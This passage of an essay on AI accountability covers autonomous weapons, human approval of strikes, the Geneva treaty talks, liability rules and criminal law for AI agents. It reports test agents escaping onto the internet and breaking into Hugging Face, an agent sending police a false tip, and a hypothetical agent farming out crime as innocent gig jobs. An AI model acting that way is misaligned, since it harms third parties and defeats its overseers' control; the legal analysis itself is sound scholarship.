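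One of Gogoshin's examples comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to fire workers when something went wrong on the assembly line, so workers hid small faults until they became big ones. The company later began treating fault reports as useful and looking for causes in the whole process, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

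These cases are a good argument for not punishing honest mistakes, at least where an organisation wants to find them. They are less relevant to an executive who hides a bad test result at a company that profits from concealing the danger, because Toyota's managers wanted to know about the faults. Blaming people who suppress reports may even be necessary to protect those who make them.

Gogoshin would allow an AI system only if everyone with a legitimate stake in it, or their representatives, fully endorsed its use. They would need to know what it does and how often it fails, and the system would have to be necessary and serve the public interest. A city could come close to meeting these conditions for an automated fleet by consulting cyclists, pedestrians and drivers, although a single opponent could block it if "fully" means unanimously. For weapons, the endorsement condition seems impossible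 to meet, because the people most at risk include civilians in an enemy country, and armies are unlikely to ask for their consent.

### Are weapons different?

Suppose that human soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a war, 40 of them through war crimes, and that robots would kill 60 with nobody to blame. A civilian who didn't know whether they would be among those killed would have good reason to prefer the robots. Even if respect for people isn't something to trade against lives, as Sparrow could say, it is hard to see how choosing the army that kills more of these civilians would respect them.

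It is hard to know whether the numbers are right. Police and journalists can count car crashes because they happen on public streets, but armies test weapons in secret and have little reason to count the enemy's dead carefully.

Motives differ too. A car company doesn't want its cars to hit anyone, but some commanders do want to kill civilians, and a supposed malfunction would give them a convenient excuse. If somebody has to explain every attack and keep records, it is harder to disguise a massacre as an accident. These are good reasons to be stricter about weapons than about cars. They rest on responsibility protecting civilians, so they would still apply if nobody cared about having someone to blame.

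### A person who has to approve

One popular remedy is to require a person to approve each attack. Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement eventually, partly because once one country has weapons that attack without approval, its rivals will be under pressure to build them too.

While human approval is required, its value depends on what the approver can do. Imagine an operator who reviews 600 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift, which leaves one minute for each. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, 30 of the targets are wrong. An operator who sees only the machine's label, such as "enemy vehicle", can't tell which 30, and more time wouldn't help. Blaming the operator for approving one of them would make the operator a moral crumple zone. The officer who designed the procedure is a much better candidate for blame.

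Suppose the operator instead has live video, enough time to watch it, and a commander who doesn't punish refusals. If the video shows children getting out of the vehicle and the operator approves the strike anyway, resentment of the operator is clearly fitting. The approver needs independent information, time to use it, and real freedom to refuse.

The same is true of approving an AI agent's actions. If a coding agent requests permission 200 times a day, its user will soon click "yes" without reading. A rare warning that the next command will permanently erase live customer data and the backups gives the user a real decision to make.

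A bad approval rule can create blameworthy people without preventing any harm. Suppose the city puts a human monitor in every automated car. Attentive monitors could prevent 15 of the 60 deaths, but these monitors get bored, look at their phones and prevent none. Sixty people still die, but 15 monitors are now to blame for deaths that they could have prevented and the city could have predicted. If the lack of anyone to blame were in itself a reason against the fleet, adding the monitors would have made the fleet more acceptable. But it made things worse, which is a strong reason to doubt that a lack of anyone to blame matters in itself.

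### The Geneva talks

Sparrow's argument has also influenced diplomacy. Simpson and Müller note that Human Rights Watch credited his objection in a 2012 report that called for a ban on robot weapons. States have discussed such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't be transferred to machines.

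That principle doesn't settle whether there should be a ban. Supporters of a treaty can cite it as a reason to forbid weapons that no human adequately controls, while opponents can accept it and argue that commanders already answer for the weapons they use.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". This argument is about harm and doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted a treaty negotiated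 within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 parties can block the rest. The talks broke down on November 21. The Guardian stressed Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reported that diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Instead, the conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not create any legal obligations.

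If states do agree on rules, their effect will depend largely on what the rules require of the humans involved. An army could comply with a rule that a named officer must approve every attack while giving that officer only one minute per target. Limits on where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target would be harder to satisfy as a formality, and they would protect civilians even when nobody is to blame.

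## How liability law assigns payment and punishment

A company whose records an AI agent deleted would have to rely on liability law rather than a weapons treaty. Liability law can make someone pay even when nobody deserves blame. We can judge such a law by whether it compensates victims, deters future accidents, publicly identifies wrongdoers, and spares people who did nothing wrong. A law may meet only some of these criteria. For example, an insurance fund that pays every victim without investigating fault compensates well but doesn't show who was careless.

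### Three ways to decide who pays

Suppose a dental practice hires a contractor to move its records to a new server. The contractor uses an AI agent, which deletes the billing records, and the practice loses $100,000. The practice could sue the contractor or the company that developed the agent.

Under the rule of *negligence*, the practice wins only if it shows that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. These conditions are close to those for ordinary blame, so the public can usually learn something about who did wrong from a finding of negligence, and careful defendants pay nothing. The match is imperfect because courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, so a contractor who tried hard but wasn't very competent can still lose.

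Negligence can also be hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules, argues that victims can't prove it when only a few developers have access to the evidence about a model's design, training and safety.

Even with perfect evidence, negligence law deters less than it might. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained why in 1980, and the dental case can illustrate his point. Suppose the agent destroys a client's records once in every 1,000 jobs, for an expected loss of $100 a job. An automatic backup would halve the risk for $40 a job. Omitting it is negligent because it would prevent $50 in expected losses. A contractor who adds the backup has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining accidents, which cost other people an average of $50 a job. If the agent saves the contractor $70 a job, the contractor will use it, even though the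 backup and the remaining accidents together cost $90.

Under *strict liability*, the contractor would pay for every loss, careless or not. Using the agent would then cost the contractor the full $90 to save $70, so the contractor would move the records by hand until agents became safer. (Clients who understood the risk might demand a discount under either rule, but a stranger whose data the agent destroyed would have no such opportunity.)

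In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence seems adequate for identifying careless people, but it leaves victims to bear whatever risk remains after everyone has been careful.

The Future of Life Institute compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. A blasting company typically pays for its neighbours' broken windows even if it set the charges carefully, and nobody has to conclude that it did wrong. The company chose a dangerous business, earns money from it and can buy insurance, and much the same is true of a large AI developer. A small contractor has a stronger objection to paying without fault, since one uninsured loss could end the business.

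Most AI systems are less dangerous than dynamite, so a law might reserve the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers that borrows from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. Under the proposal, a city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner must put right its occasional mistakes. A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation, but its owner can still pay for any harm. The hardest cases are "wolves", dangerous agents with no identifiable owner. Strict liability can't help their victims, because nobody can be identified to pay compensation.

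*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. His *AI and Liability* (2026) describes how Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and lost the case. In June 2026, a German court also held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries.

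However, an employer is normally liable for an employee's act only if the act was wrongful, and a machine can't be negligent in law. One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. A technician who wiped a server without checking what was on it would have been careless, so the contractor would have to pay, even if it had chosen a reputable agent and supervised it properly. If a hidden fault in the server would have fooled any technician, the contractor would owe nothing. This rule is stricter than ordinary negligence but less strict than the rule for blasting. The rule still doesn't settle whose agent the AI was. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that US law is unclear about whether responsibility lies with the company that built a model or the business that used it.

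### How one percent of the fault can cost $99,000

Courts often have to divide a loss among several parties. Suppose a jury assigns 98 percent of the fault to the contractor, 1 percent to the developer and 1 percent to the dental practice, which kept poor backups. The contractor turns out to have no money and no insurance. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror experiment, use the same figures to explain the main American rules:

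| Rule | Developer owes | Practice receives |
|---|---|---|
| *Proportionate liability*: each defendant pays only its own share | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| *Joint and several liability*: the victim may collect everything from any defendant at fault | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| Joint liability only for a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| *Contributory negligence*: a victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 |

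The first three rules subtract $1,000 for the practice's own fault. Under joint liability the developer could normally try to recover $98,000 from the contractor, but here that right is worthless.

Somebody has to bear the contractor's unpaid part, and the only candidates are the developer and the practice. The practice was no more at fault than the developer and has already suffered the loss, so charging the developer 99 times its share is less unfair than it may seem. Joint liability also gives developers a reason to insist that their business customers carry insurance. The verdict still records that the developer was 1 percent at fault, so the payment needn't mislead anyone about blame.

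Rules with thresholds are harder to defend. In some states, a victim with half or more of the fault gets nothing. A practice would recover $51,000 if it was 49 percent at fault, but nothing if it was 50 percent at fault. Such rules may also distort how juries assign fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite an observational study in which juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50 percent in states where that would bar compensation.

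They propose a narrow exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable. This would protect victims when a defendant is insolvent and spare careful companies, but it wouldn't restore damages a jury had subtracted for the victim's own fault.

### What legislators have chosen

Recent laws and proposals differ mainly over whether a company that took reasonable care still has to pay:

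| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Can a careful company avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Not if its product is defective, with a few exceptions |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Usually, but not by arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Signed, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | It pays according to its share of the fault |
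| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate | Proposal | Yes, if a developer's safeguards were reasonable |
| CLAIM Act, US House of Representatives | Draft | No |

The EU directive replaces one from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

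The directive also covers machines that keep learning after their release, the kind that worried Matthias. Courts must consider this ability when they decide whether a product is defective. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. But another provision, which member states may remove, excuses a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Courts will have to decide how far this provision protects a company whose machine learned something nobody could have predicted.

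The directive wouldn't help the dental practice, because it compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data not used professionally. A patient injured by a faulty AI system could claim, but a business that lost its billing records would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have made such claims easier. It applied to lawsuits based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

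The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a lawsuit by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Labor unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

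A defendant in California therefore can't argue that "the agent decided to delete the records", but can still argue that "we had no reason to expect that it would". The second excuse was always the better one, and the argument for a responsibility gap depends on it. The statute stops companies from making Air Canada's argument, but a victim who sues for negligence must still show that someone failed to take ordinary care.

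Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, addresses discrimination. It covers technology that materially influences decisions it defines as important, in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Instead, the act determines how courts divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits that people can already bring. A lawsuit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

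Suppose an employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects an applicant, who loses $100,000, and a court finds the employer 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent. The developer would owe $30,000, or nothing if the employer used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that the act adds no joint liability beyond what existing law allows, so if the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may never receive the other $70,000. Dividing damages by fault matches payment to blame more closely than joint liability does, but it makes compensation less reliable.

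The act also restricts contracts in which one party promises to cover the cost of another's discrimination. The Future of Life Institute complains that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the underlying model. Such contracts, made before any accident happens, can undo a careful division of fault.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes furthest. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested a narrower rule to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. According to *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse), he would apply strict liability to developers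 and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident seriously injures or kills someone. An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead use product liability, allowing claims for defective design or failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

### Crimes of intent

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the open internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing.

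Ohm told the senators that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the Hugging Face incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment". But prosecutors can't make that substitution, because the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue a charge under the law as it stands.

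Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees in part. Kajunju thinks only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they might. After a second, third or fourth case, a company that lets it happen again has at least acted knowingly.

This seems half right. A company that has seen several break-ins by its agents and changes nothing is reckless, but it doesn't know when one of them is entering a particular computer. A statute that requires awareness of the particular break-in may therefore not apply to the company, even if the company deserves blame.

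Stanciuc also reports the view of Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. Weil thinks existing law may leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something we would prosecute a person for. This can happen even when somebody is blameworthy, because legislators wrote the offences for people who commit their own crimes. They could close this gap by making reckless deployment an offence, without settling whether a machine can have intentions.

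The gap could grow if agents hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical agent that splits a crime into tasks that look innocent separately and posts them as jobs on an online labor platform. A courier who delivers a package without knowing what is in it has no criminal intent. When a human criminal uses an unwitting helper, the law treats the criminal as having done the act. Here the planner is software, and the user may have asked only for something legal.

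The US administration has argued that liability is a better safeguard than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI is safest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, shares this view. Taken literally, Bessent's phrase describes strict liability, which would require changing the law for many of these harms. The White House also persuaded AI executives to sign safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

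Lawsuits deter companies only if the companies expect to lose and victims have enough at stake to sue. Suing over a false tip that wastes an hour of police time isn't worth a lawyer's fee, even if the tip reveals a serious fault in the model that sent it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards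 in place. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

"Should have known" is a familiar standard for civil claims, but it is a low one for prison because it can imprison an executive who never thought of the danger. Danaher's standard for retribution would exempt such an executive unless the negligence was gross, and criminal courts often require something similar. Requiring recklessness for prison but only ordinary negligence for compensation would fit blame better. It would also avoid a milder version of the injustice many people see in Yamashita's conviction.

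*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, which seems clearly fair. It also proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Most users who ignore a well-known risk are at least negligent, so the people convicted under this rule would usually be at fault to some degree. But the rule would also convict a user who knew the risk, took every sensible precaution and was unlucky.

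### A jury punishes Tesla

Civil courts in the United States can also order a defendant to pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation, to punish and deter bad conduct. The best-known example involving automated driving is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

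In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so Tesla owed only its share, about $43 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial and wasn't a defendant. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

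The division of fault also affected the dispute over punitive damages. Tesla said a pretrial agreement limited them to three times the compensation. Tesla calculated the limit from its own share of the compensation, which would have reduced the punitive damages to about $129 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the full $129 million in compensation, which would have allowed up to $387 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and left the $243 million award in place. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

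Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. By awarding them as well as compensation, the jury condemned Tesla's conduct, even though it assigned most of the fault to the driver. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the criminal courts dealt only with Rafaela Vasquez, and no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

The verdict does fairly well on the other tests too. It compensates the plaintiffs, although the jury decided more than six years after the crash and an appeal could delay payment further. An award this size gives other carmakers a reason to check where drivers use their systems. The verdict spares the blameless only if the jury judged Tesla correctly, but the jurors at least had to consider Tesla's conduct before punishing it.

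### Damages for a near-miss

Ordinary lawsuits can't deter a company from risking a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes addressing this with punitive damages in smaller cases. If an accident does limited harm but shows that something far worse could have happened, the developer would pay for the harm and also for having risked the worse outcome.

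The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers:

1. A company worth $100 billion releases a model with a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million.
2. The company can't pay more than it is worth, so the most it can expect to pay for a disaster is one millionth of $100 billion, or $100,000. The other $9.9 million of expected damage gives it no financial reason to be careful.
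3. The same flaw is likely to cause about two small accidents whose victims can sue.
4. If courts add $4.95 million to the damages in each of those cases, the company can expect to pay the missing $9.9 million.

The company then has a reason to spend up to $10 million removing the flaw, even if the disaster never happens. Weil would also treat developing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability, and he suggests that legislators require developers to carry insurance.

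The method is weak because nobody knows the probability in the first step. If the true chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the extra damages should be ten times higher. A jury that has just heard about a frightening accident is unlikely to choose well between those figures. Still, without the extra damages, the law in effect treats this part of the risk as zero, which is probably a worse estimate.

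American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The punitive award against Tesla was about five times its share of the losses. If the small accident were the dental practice's $100,000 loss, an extra $4.95 million would be almost fifty times the compensation. And if an agent nearly causes a disaster but harms nobody, there is no plaintiff to sue.

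Weil would allow punitive damages even when no human had been malicious or reckless. That makes sense as a way of making developers pay for the risks they create, but calling the payment "punitive" is a mistake because the public would reasonably take it to mean that somebody behaved terribly. Legislators could avoid both this problem and the limit on punitive awards by creating a separate risk charge. A regulator with technical staff could calculate the charge after any serious near-miss, whether or not anyone sued.

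### Paying and punishing without fault

Strict liability gets money to victims faster, but the case may end before anyone asks why the accident happened. Crime victims often want acknowledgement as well as payment, and a cheque from an insurer provides little of it. But a company that has to pay anyway has less to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas under negligence law its lawyers may tell it to say nothing.

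New Zealand separates payment from blame. Since 1974, a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries without proof of fault, and in return injured people mostly can't sue for compensation. A patient who believes a doctor was careless can complain to an independent commissioner, who can investigate and publish a finding, but the payment doesn't depend on it. A similar arrangement for AI could pay the family of someone killed by a driverless car within weeks and publish an account of the cause later, as the NTSB does for crashes. This might not satisfy a family who wanted someone to suffer, but neither would a negligence trial if the evidence showed that everyone had been careful.

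The scheme would deter companies only if it charged them for the accidents they cause. If taxpayers funded it, or all AI companies paid equal shares, the contractor in the dental case would have no financial reason to add a $40 backup. Premiums that rise with each firm's accident record would give the contractor a reason to add it.

Punishing people without fault is much harder to justify than making them pay. A company that pays for a loss it couldn't have prevented can treat the payment as a cost of doing business, but a criminal conviction would falsely label it a wrongdoer. The usual defence of strict offences is that they spare prosecutors from having to prove carelessness and make companies extremely cautious. That may justify a modest fine for selling contaminated food, where the penalty carries little stigma, but it doesn't justify imprisoning an engineer. The Model Penal Code, an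 influential 1962 template for American criminal law, similarly permits liability without fault generally only for minor violations, which can't lead to prison.

Fines that don't require proof of fault could still be useful against AI companies that don't report incidents promptly. After Anthropic disclosed the false tip, a White House group warned AI companies that it wouldn't tolerate delayed notification. A fixed fine for each day of delay would be easy to apply. It would seldom punish a blameless company, because a company nearly always controls whether it sends a report, even when it couldn't control what its agent did.
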